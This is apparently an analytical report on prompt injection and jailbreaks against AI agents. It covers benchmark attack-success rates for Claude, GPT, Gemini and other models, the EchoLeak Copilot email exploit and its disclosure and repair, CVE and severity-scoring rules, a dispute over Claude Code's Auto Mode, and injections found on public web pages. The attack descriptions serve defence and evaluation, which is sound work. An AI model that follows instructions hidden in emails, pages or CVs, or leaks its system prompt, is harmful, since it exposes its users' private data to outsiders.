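| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

Sources disagree on which test produced these figures. Narisetty and colleagues attribute them to a coding test that used Shade, an automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan. But Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, the report published with the model, gives much lower rates for that test with extended reasoning switched on: 0.3 per cent at one attempt and 10 per cent at 200. The card reports results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts only for Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes the figures to a Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic charts ART results twice, once for indirect injections alone and once with direct injections and jailbreaks included. The Decoder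 doesn't specify which chart it is quoting, so the figures may cover more than indirect injection.

ART is a demanding test because it uses attacks that worked on several leading models. Gray Swan collected them from thousands of people who attacked the models in its online arena. The Decoder reports attack success rates as high as 92 per cent for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

In 37 per cent of cases, a hundred attempts on Opus 4.5 all failed. If every attempt had been independent, with the same chance of success, at least one would almost always have worked. The most likely reason for the failures is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose attempts succeed 7.5 per cent of the time against 63 per cent of targets and never against the rest. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 0.63 × 7.5 = 4.7 per cent, and the formula, applied only to the weaker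 targets, gives 34 per cent at ten attempts and 63 per cent at a hundred. These results are very close to the reported figures, but the calculation uses two adjustable numbers to fit three, so other explanations could fit too. For example, similar attacks may fail together. The figures also cannot distinguish a target against which attempts never succeed from one against which they succeed once in ten thousand times.

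An attacker can also learn from earlier attempts, in which case the formula underestimates the chance of a successful attack. Deep and colleagues had an automated attacker try to extract secrets from a system prompt, making ten attempts per round and learning from each round. Five defences, including warnings in the prompt and a filter on the user's messages, had not fully failed after 25 rounds, so a tester who stopped at those 250 attempts would have passed them. In longer runs all five failed fully, the first in round 39 and the last in round 277. The attacker typically made little progress for a long time and then suddenly got almost everything.

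A firm therefore can't calculate its risk over a hundred attempts from the success rate for a single attempt. It needs results for several different numbers of attempts, and must know whether the attacker learned from earlier attempts.

### Claude's scores through 2026

Anthropic's system cards are detailed enough to follow one company's models through the year, but the tests changed so often that the trend is hard to read. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, released in February, resisted all injections in a coding test, even when the attacker had 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases, or 57.1 per cent with extra safeguards. The last two figures match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later tests of this kind, so each scenario changes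 the result by about seven points.

No attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in its computer-use test when it used extended reasoning. Opus 4.6 looks far worse, but a harder test may explain some of the difference, because Anthropic had called the older test saturated and promised stronger attacks.

In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. The next month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 said the company had retired the ART benchmark because recent Claude models scored at or near the maximum, which made them hard to tell apart. Gray Swan built the replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, with British and American government institutes and several model developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks.

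Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.6 per cent against Mythos 5 and 2.0 per cent against Opus 5. These rates can be compared because they come from the same benchmark. The 63 per cent figure from eight months earlier came from different attacks and a different number of attempts, so comparing it with the 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 would not measure Anthropic's progress.

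Anthropic also tested browser agents in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. It ran the models first without added safeguards and then with auto mode, which screens what the agent reads and checks the actions it proposes. These results are for models using extended reasoning:

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
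| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 | 1 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 | 0 |

Mythos 5, the most capable model, did almost as badly as Opus 4.8, while Sonnet 5, from a smaller and cheaper line, did best. Anthropic's earlier browser test, from late 2025, can't be added to this table. It used an attacker that combined known techniques, and Anthropic reported 8 per cent for Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 1.4 per cent with them. Opus 4.8's 31.5 per cent more likely reflects better attacks than a fourfold loss of resistance.

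### The same model, six weeks later

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives the clearest evidence of how much a score depends on the test. Gray Swan's benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Fable 5.1 did best, with an attack success rate of 1.0 per cent within 15 attempts. Opus 5, which had scored 2.0 per cent in July, scored 4.8 per cent on the larger benchmark.

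The coding results changed far more. Gray Swan ran its existing Shade attacker again, followed by a stronger version that had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Both made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The table gives the share of successful attempts against models using extended reasoning:

| Model | Existing attacker, July | Existing attacker, September | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with input filter |
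|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5 | | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Fable 5.1 | | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

In July, about one attempt in 180 succeeded, which could have led an outsider to think Opus 5 was nearly safe for coding. Less than six weeks later, 91 per cent of attempts succeeded, and the attacker broke all 40 scenarios even with the filter on. Anthropic describes the conditions as highly permissive because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios, whereas a criminal seldom knows the exact setting and may attract attention after a few failures. That is a good reason to doubt that attacks would succeed as often in ordinary use. But the July attacker had also practised on the test scenarios, so the July figure was low because that attacker was weaker.

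Part of the smaller rise, from 0.56 to 2.68 per cent, came from a change in testing. In September, Anthropic tested its models for the first time as customers use them, with the classifiers that pass some requests to an older model. In the coding test, the cybersecurity classifier sent 57 per cent of Opus 5's answered requests and 95 per cent of Fable 5.1's to Opus 4.8, which is more vulnerable to prompt injection. The classifier is meant to stop customers from misusing the product, but it made the product more vulnerable to attacks by outsiders. Fable 5.1's score of 9.26 per cent therefore largely measures Opus 4.8.

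No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, or in 2,826 such requests with the stronger attacker. These results may overstate the model's own resistance. The classifier picks out requests that look like hacking, and injections aimed at coding agents often do, so Fable 5.1 may have answered mainly the weaker attacks. Only a test with the classifier switched off could separate the model's resistance from the classifier's effect.

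Fable 5.1 was therefore the best Claude model on Gray Swan's benchmark but worse than Opus 5 against the existing coding attacker. It also did slightly worse in a revised browser test without safeguards, where 2.64 per cent of attempts succeeded, compared with 2.09 per cent for Opus 5. Most of the successful attacks, 21 of 29, again went through one of the older models.

The September card also corrects a mistake that nobody outside could have found from the July figures. Gray Swan had run some tests labelled "without thinking" with the models' extended reasoning still available. In the computer-use test, the figure for Opus 5 without reasoning rose from 0.39 per cent in July to 3.57 per cent in September, though some of the rise may have come from requests being passed to Opus 4.8.

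Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, announcing their successors on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Newer models sometimes did worse than older ones over the previous year, so a buyer shouldn't assume that the successors are as resistant as the models they replaced.

### What zero out of 129 can show

With auto mode on, Opus 5 resisted every attack in all 129 browser scenarios. If an attacker with ten attempts could break a share *q* of all similar scenarios, the chance of seeing no successful attacks would be (1 − *q*)¹²⁹. That chance is 5 per cent when *q* is 2.3 per cent, so the true share is below 2.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit. If the true share were one scenario in a thousand, a test of this size would still find no successful attacks 88 per cent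 of the time.

Counting attempts instead of scenarios gives a more flattering limit of 0.23 per cent (3 divided by 1,290 attempts). But the scenario is the safer unit, because attempts at the same scenario are not independent. Without safeguards, about 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, all in 11 scenarios. If each attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the successes would have been spread over about 40 scenarios.

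Both limits hold only if future attacks resemble those in the test, as they would if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of everything an agent will meet. Anthropic selected the scenarios, and attackers will look for whatever the selection missed. Anthropic called the July test adaptive, but in September it dropped the word and explained that it had developed the attacks in its revised browser test against Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models. If it built the July set the same way, nobody in that test was adapting attacks to Opus 5 or to auto mode.

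In the September test of 110 scenarios, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 with auto mode on. That result is still informative, because 81 of the same scenarios broke Opus 4.8 without safeguards and only one broke it with auto mode. This difference is strong evidence that auto mode stops attacks of this kind. One attack succeeded against Fable 5, after the system had passed the work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic classed it as low in severity.

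### What the other companies publish

Other large developers publish less, and their results are hard to compare. OpenAI's figure of 0.05 per cent for GPT-5.6 covers only direct injections from its own GPT-Red, Meta's 0.7 per cent for Muse Spark 1.1 covers only first attempts on AgentDojo, and Google gives no figures for Workspace.

Gray Swan's benchmark provides a common measure. These are the results that Anthropic published:

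| Developer | Model | Success within 15 attempts | Version of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 2.0% | July |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 16.5% | July |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | July |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | September |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | September |

In an outside test, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model in that series, succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time, about 60 times the rate OpenAI reported from its own attacker. The two tests use different kinds of injection, so the figures don't contradict each other. But a model trained against one attacker will do best against that attacker, so buyers should give more weight to the outside figure. Sol was hardly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, which scored 20.8 per cent. The two smaller GPT-5.6 models did worse, at 30.4 and 43.9 per cent.

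Gray Swan's benchmark is itself static. Competitors wrote the attacks against other models, and the organisers kept those that worked on several. Models used in the competition usually do worse on the benchmark because some of the attacks were designed for them. Anthropic therefore warned in July that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result wasn't comparable, and in September it left out models that competitors had recently targeted. This avoids penalising those models, but the remaining scores are all for models that nobody in the competition was trying to break.

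Anthropic has an obvious interest in a table it leads, and Gray Swan supplies the company with testing tools. The benchmark is more credible because government institutes and rival developers were involved, and the rival models ran with whatever safeguards their public versions had. Anthropic also discloses more than the others, which exposes it to embarrassment they avoid. Readers know that a new attacker broke Opus 5 in every coding scenario only because Anthropic published the result. If a company reports only one low number from a static test, its model may be weaker or stronger than Opus 5, and the company itself may not know which.

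### Tests by outsiders

Outside researchers can choose their own attacks, although many also have commercial interests. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a leaderboard entry from May 2026, lists attack success rates of 10.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, 16.6 per cent for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, 27.2 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude again does best, which supports Anthropic's claim to be ahead. But its rate is well above the zero that Anthropic measured in its coding test, so a buyer who had read only that result would have badly underestimated the risk in other settings.

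Deep and colleagues, from the security company Swept AI and the University of Michigan, also tested three commercial models with their standard safety settings on and no other defence. All three revealed every secret in their system prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 reached full disclosure within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst result. Each model also wrote the attacks on itself, so Claude's slower disclosure could mean that it is harder to fool or that it is worse at writing attacks.

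Ordinary software that blocked any answer containing passages from the system prompt was the only single defence that never failed in the researchers' tests. It faced 15,000 attacks, both alone and with other defences. However, the researchers checked answers only for the secrets themselves, the chatbot's name and runs of at least seven words copied from the prompt, which is almost the same text the software was blocking. A disguised secret could have got past both the software and the researchers' check. The result supports using such software against careless leaks, but it doesn't establish that no information escaped.

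Scoring is a problem in other tests too. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, because attackers can fool the models that researchers often use as graders. In its late-2025 browser test, Anthropic used one of its own small models as the grader and expected it to count some failed attacks as successes, which makes a product look less secure than it is. The opposite error, missing successful attacks, is harder to notice because few people investigate a good result.

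### Nearly solved, or unsolvable?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called the clean browser result a big deal because OpenAI had admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who found Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" and was more excited by this than by its other scores.

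The optimists can point to attacks that broke Opus 4.8 in 81 browser scenarios but broke Opus 5 in 11, and auto mode stopped the rest. An attacker who relies on known techniques is now much less likely to succeed against a well-defended browser agent than a year ago.

OpenAI instead doubts that anyone can guarantee that no future attack will succeed. Passing any number of tests can't settle that, because the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it. Both views can be right if "solved" means that successful attacks are rare in one view and impossible in the other.

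The coding results are a reason to doubt even the weaker claim. Opus 5 looked almost as secure in coding as in browsing until Gray Swan trained a better attacker, and Anthropic has published no comparable test of auto mode in the browser. Until someone runs one, the filters are worth using but are a poor reason to give a browser agent access to a firm's bank account.

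## How are flaws found, reported and repaired after release?

Opus 5 was already on sale when Gray Swan's stronger attacker broke it in every coding scenario. When someone finds a flaw in traditional software after release, they report it to the supplier, who rates its severity, writes a fix, checks that the fix works and tells the public. Companies now handle flaws in language models the same way, but the process fits imperfectly because a model's flaw may not behave the same way each time and engineers may not be able to remove it.

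EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, was found, reported and repaired in the first half of 2025. Copilot is the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about their work, it read the email along with the firm's own files, and its answer could pass private data to the attacker without anyone clicking anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe how the attack got past a filter for injected instructions, another filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule limiting which sites the page could contact. They call it the first real-world exploit of its kind. The product was real, but there is no evidence that anyone except the researchers used the attack.

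### Finding and reporting a flaw

The startup Aim Security found EchoLeak in January 2025 after spending about three months working out how Copilot was built, according to Goldman (2025) in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. The company reported the flaw privately to Microsoft with a working demonstration.

One demonstration is enough to confirm most ordinary bugs, because the same input produces the same fault. A model's answers involve chance, so hostile text may work on one run and fail on the next. If an attack works once in a hundred runs, an engineer who tries it ten times has a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need 299 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once. A useful report therefore includes the number of attempts as well as the text. It also names the exact version of the model, because the supplier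 may change the model at any time.

Many firms run bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. According to CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident response centre, GitLab, which makes software for storing and managing code, learned of a prompt injection flaw through its bounty programme on the platform HackerOne and fixed it in numbered releases. Google also rewards people who report flaws in its AI products. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July 2026, it opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that concern cybersecurity.

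A programme for reporting jailbreaks has to define what counts as one. Anthropic excludes techniques that get Claude to reveal its system prompt, because it doesn't consider them a cybersecurity risk. Deep and colleagues counted the same behaviour as a complete failure, because they had put secrets in the prompts they tested. Whether revealing the prompt is a flaw therefore depends on what the firm using the model has written in it.

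### Rating its severity

Software firms usually rate a flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a number from 0 to 10. A formula calculates the number from the answers to fixed questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much confidential data the flaw exposes.

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 (critical), while America's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5 (high). GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, records both scores and the assessments behind them. Microsoft and the NVD agreed that the attacker needed no account and no click from the user, and that the loss of confidentiality was high. They disagreed on whether the attacker could alter anything and whether the damage spread beyond the flawed component. Deciding that the damage spread is enough to raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6. This is hard to judge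 for an assistant that reads everything its user can read, because nobody has clearly defined where the component ends.

CVSS fits jailbreaks much worse. It measures damage to a system, and a jailbreak may leave the developer's system unharmed while giving the user something dangerous to use elsewhere. Anthropic has therefore drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores each jailbreak on four questions:

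| Question | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the attacker gain? | Widely available tools can already do the same | It speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| How broad is the gain? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| How easily does it become an attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
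| How easily can attackers get it? | It takes months to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that gives the attacker nothing new is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic may raise a level at its discretion but may not lower it.

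Unlike a CVSS base score, this rating can fall even if nobody fixes anything. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

The Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable 5 would also have scored at or near zero on the scale, since every other model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration code. The US government nevertheless responded with export controls, and Anthropic argues that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. The scale could supply one, but others should check it before relying on it, because Anthropic lost its product for more than two weeks over an incident that its own scale rates as trivial. Because the scale measures gain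 against widely available tools, one developer's weak safeguards also lower the severity rating of the next developer's jailbreak.

Anthropic says it will start on preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that criminals are using to cripple power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

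### When an injection gets a CVE number

EchoLeak's official name is CVE-2025-32711. A CVE number is the standard identifier for a publicly disclosed software flaw, and it gives suppliers, customers and scanning tools a common way to refer to that flaw. Several hundred organisations can assign the numbers, including many suppliers, such as Microsoft, that number flaws in their own products.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability to include behaviour that lets someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". An organisation that assigns CVE numbers may not refuse one solely because the product uses AI, and should assign one if it still can't decide after a reasonable effort. If the supplier declines to number a flaw that is already public, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, another body must decide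 whether the flaw exists and get it numbered.

Under another rule, however, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or has been built incorrectly. A filter for hostile prompts can fairly be called inherently imperfect. Under these rules, a new wording that gets past a filter would seldom qualify for its own number, but an application that lets a fooled model send out private files could.

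This division has support within the CVE programme. In October 2025, a working group drafting guidance on AI flaws, including prompt injection, stressed to the CVE Board that most of the problems arise in applications, not in models (CVE Board, 2025). NVIDIA argues that a model's susceptibility to adversarial text is a statistical property that application designers must allow for, and that CVE numbers should generally go to applications and frameworks.

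NVIDIA also publishes models, so this position reduces its own work. The position is sound for the recruiter's agent, where giving the agent an email account did more harm than any property of the model. It is less convincing when retraining makes a large difference. One class of attack that nearly always worked on GPT-5.1 usually failed on GPT-5.6, and a firm still using the older model would have benefited from a numbered warning.

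Recent CVE numbers mostly follow the division between flaws in software and flaws in a model's behaviour. Amazon's toolkit for building agents received one in August 2026 because a crafted prompt could bypass the step where a person approves code before it runs. GCVE lists the remedy as an upgrade to version 0.8.5, as for any other software. But PointGuard AI's *Millie Chatbot Prompt Injection Vulnerability (CVE-2026-4399)* describes a number given to a chatbot because users could get around its restrictions with prompts, which is much closer to a flaw in a model's behaviour. The classification of these attacks is also uncertain. The prompt injection entry in the official catalogue of weaknesses, as CIRCL reproduces it, includes a warning that indirect injections and jailbreaks may have some other root cause.

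The developers with the most at stake have so far had a small part in these decisions. Lindsey Cerkovnik, an official at CISA, the American agency that funds the CVE programme, said in April 2026 that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic should be better represented in it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*.

### Fixing it and checking the fix

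Microsoft first tried to fix EchoLeak in April 2025, found further problems in May and finished the repair that month. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman the process had taken five months, which he considered very long. He blamed the flaw's novelty, saying it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

The known repairs changed the software around the model. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now strips certain links and images from outside content, and has reportedly let firms stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. Engineers can read and test such rules. The rules block a way for data to leave, but they don't make the model better at recognising a hostile email.

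A repair to the model itself is harder to check. When a programmer patches ordinary software, colleagues can read the changed lines and see why the old attack no longer works. Retraining changes a vast number of weights, none of which corresponds to a rule about email, so the developer can only test the new model. Testing the original attack isn't enough because, as David C points out, there are endless ways to rephrase it. A tester needs about 3,000 failed attempts in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that an attack now works less than once in a thousand attempts, and even that result covers only wordings like the ones tested.

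Anthropic took less than three weeks to produce a classifier for the Amazon technique, and it blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards in place before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. Blocking 99 per cent of attempts is a good result for a jailbreak, but an SQL injection flaw that still worked once in a hundred attempts would not count as fixed.

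Repairs can also cause new problems. The new classifier blocked harmless programming requests more often, and Anthropic's September tests showed that a filter against misuse can leave a product more vulnerable to prompt injections. A conventional patch can break something too, but programmers can often tell from the code which functions it affects. After retraining a model or changing a filter, the developer has to repeat every important test, including those for ordinary usefulness.

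The numbering rules are designed for fixes that are occasionally incomplete. If a fix leaves some insecurity behind, the organisation may treat the remainder as a new vulnerability or keep the old number. Almost every repair to a model is incomplete, so treating remainders as new vulnerabilities could produce a number for every successful paraphrase of the attack, while keeping the old number could leave it open indefinitely.

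Hosted models have a large advantage over conventional software, because the company running them can repair a flaw without customers installing anything. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak this way, on its own servers, whereas conventional patches often wait for months until somebody applies them. Older tools for tracking vulnerabilities don't account for such repairs. In November 2026, a year and a half after the repair, the automated forecast attached to EchoLeak's record was still about a 7 per cent chance of exploitation within 30 days. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the advantage, because it can't update the copies that people have downloaded.

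### Telling the public

Aim waited until Microsoft had fixed the flaw before publishing its research on 11 June 2025, the same day as Microsoft's advisory. It hoped that other suppliers with similar flaws would "wake up". They had already had some warning, because the attack was an extended variant of one that researchers had found in a dozen products, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025).

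Researchers who find an ordinary flaw usually keep it secret until a fix is ready. A jailbreak may never have a complete fix, so there is no obvious time to publish it, and the same text may also work on other companies' models. Anthropic's scale gives its lowest score for discoverability to a difficult technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. That is reasonable as an estimate of danger, but it gives a company another reason to keep quiet, and customers can't take precautions against a weakness they haven't heard of. Anthropic promises to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing. The CVE rules are stricter about disclosure, because anyone who assigns a number must make sure the flaw becomes public or withdraw the number.

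### The dispute over Auto Mode

In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that he could get Claude Code, running Opus 5 in Auto Mode, to execute hostile code about 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic had recently made Auto Mode the default on most of its paid plans. The report started an argument about what kind of failure this was.

Anthropic says that it spent months comparing Auto Mode with users who approve each action themselves, including in a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, and that Auto Mode did at least as well on every measure. It also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newest models in Auto Mode. Willison quotes a post suggesting that Anthropic should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". The trifecta is Willison's name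 for the combination of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. He wanted to believe that Anthropic had defeated it, but had doubts.

In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) at first presented Rehberger's report as a failure of the protection against prompt injection. Three days later he accepted a reader's objection that Claude had never followed an instruction from the hostile website. He now calls it a "confused environment attack", because the harm came from the agent's working environment. It might still count as prompt injection under the wider definition that Zhang, Bertran and colleagues proposed, since outside content influenced a decision that its source had no right to make.

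The label matters because Trajectory Labs tested only injections, so its result and Rehberger's can both be correct. With no failures in 72 scenarios, an attacker could probably break fewer than about 4 per cent of similar scenarios, but that limit doesn't apply to other kinds of attack. A buyer would have been wrong to read "none of 720" as covering hostile websites in general.

People can also disagree about whether the behaviour was a flaw. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, written when the feature was still a preview, warned that it reduces risk without eliminating it. The classifier may allow a risky action if it has too little information about the user's environment, and Anthropic recommended using the feature in isolated environments. Rehberger could therefore be seen as having demonstrated a limit that Anthropic had already described.

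The CVE rules give some support to both sides. Under them, getting past an imperfect detector such as Auto Mode's classifier is not normally a vulnerability. But a default setting that enables direct exploitation should be treated as one, and Auto Mode was a default by late August. There is an exception for defaults whose behaviour is consistently well documented and widely known. Anthropic's warning is better evidence that the behaviour was well documented than that it was widely known, because many people never read the documentation for a setting they didn't choose.

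In a few runs, Claude noticed the hostile program and tried to stop it, but Auto Mode blocked the command. This looks like a defect under any interpretation, because no sensible policy would intend it.

The practical advice is the same whichever side is right. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access, keeping passwords and keys out of their reach, and monitoring what they do. Anthropic gives similar advice more briefly, recommending isolated environments.

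### What attackers are doing

Researchers found all of these flaws. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) examined what other people are doing, using 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive collected in October 2025. The team searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches individually or in groups. More than half were harmless, for example because the page was a tutorial about prompt injection.

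That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. They came from 285 of the 24.8 million sites in the sample. Site operators had written about 80 per cent of the injections, and most of the rest were in material supplied by others, such as job advertisements. Many of the injections were meant to keep AI systems from using a site's content, to identify automated visitors or to improve a firm's reputation. The most common template, which the researchers also found through two other search services, tells the model to return random numbers.

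Few of these injections would have worked. In 5,200 trials, the researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing injections. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8 per cent of the time when they received only the plain text. When the page's structure was preserved, the rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent. The recruiter's screening program uses the riskier method, extracting the words from each CV and discarding the formatting.

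Google searched the same public archive and published similar findings in April 2026. It found pranks and attempts to promote businesses or deter AI agents. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete files, but they were crude and often looked like experiments. Google's count of malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so the rise could represent a handful of pages or thousands.

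Both studies relied heavily on familiar phrases and covered public web pages. They would have missed EchoLeak, which arrived by private email and read like a normal business message. Their results are good evidence that crude injections are rare on the web and usually fail, but weak evidence about targeted attacks.

Other sources do little to fill the gap. The security firm Expel tracks more than 1,250 CVE numbers in AI products and puts the "actual AI exploitation risk" at 4.2 per cent, but its count isn't limited to prompt injection. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools to attack agents, but this isn't evidence that they have used the tools successfully. This fits OWASP's admission that recorded incidents alone would not put prompt injection in its top ten.

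Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more for whoever controls them and criminals can use agents to make attacks cheaper. This forecast is plausible, but a firm deciding whether to deploy an agent in 2026 should not treat it as a description of current losses.

### Advice to organisations that deploy models

In his article for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C sets out four steps, which he aligns with the ETSI standard.

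First, developers who build on language models need to know that prompt injection exists, and security teams and the people responsible for the risk need to know that no product will remove it. David C advises buyers to distrust anyone who claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how they reduce it.

The second step, secure design, matters most. Ordinary software should limit what a fooled model can do. In the recruiter's case, the agent that reads CVs shouldn't be able to send email to arbitrary addresses.

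The third step is to make attacks harder, for instance by marking text from outside sources, though David C advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases.

The last step is monitoring. An organisation should work out what normal use looks like and what an attacker would want, then log enough to distinguish an attack from normal use. That may mean recording all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Failed tool calls deserve particular attention, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack before it works. If the recruiter's agent suddenly tries to email an address that its software forbids, the attempt does no harm, but the firm learns that a CV in the current batch probably contains hostile text. In experiments by Deep and colleagues, the attacker often made little progress over many rounds before it succeeded, which suggests how much warning a firm might get.

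Monitoring also has drawbacks. Complete logs of a recruitment agent would contain every applicant's CV, so the firm has to protect the logs as carefully as the CVs themselves. Logs are useless unless somebody reads the alerts. An indirect attack that an outsider has perfected elsewhere may produce no failed calls to detect.

David C advises that a job may not suit a language model if the organisation can't tolerate the risk that remains after these steps. This advice is hard to follow because the benefits of an agent are visible every day and the risk may never materialise. A useful test is to suppose that an attack has succeeded and ask whether the organisation could recover. For example, a recruiter can recover from granting one undeserved interview, but can't retrieve several hundred applicants' files once an agent has sent them to a stranger.

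### Who bears the remaining risk?

Only the developer can retrain the model, and in a hosted product it can also repair the software around the model for every customer at once, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak. But the developer doesn't know which files and accounts each customer will connect, so it can't judge how much damage a successful attack would do. The firm that deploys the model does know, and it chooses the permissions, so it is in the best position to limit the damage and should bear most of the remaining risk.

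Users have the least control, but suppliers still ask a lot of them. OpenAI advises users of its Atlas browser agent to check every confirmation request carefully and to avoid broad instructions, such as telling the agent to review their email and take whatever action is needed. The advice is sound, but users of Claude Code approve nearly every request, so a safeguard that depends on users' attention will often fail. The advice also suits agents such as OpenAI's Dots poorly, because people buy them so that they can give fewer instructions.

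With a consumer agent, no other firm deploys the product between the developer and the user. The developer designs the tools, sets the defaults and decides which actions need approval, so it has most of the deployer's responsibilities as well as its own. It should make an unsafe default safer rather than rely on a warning in the documentation.

The victim may be someone other than these three. If a hidden line makes the recruiter's agent send out the other applicants' files, those applicants lose their privacy. They did not choose the model or its permissions, and they may not know that the recruiter uses an agent.
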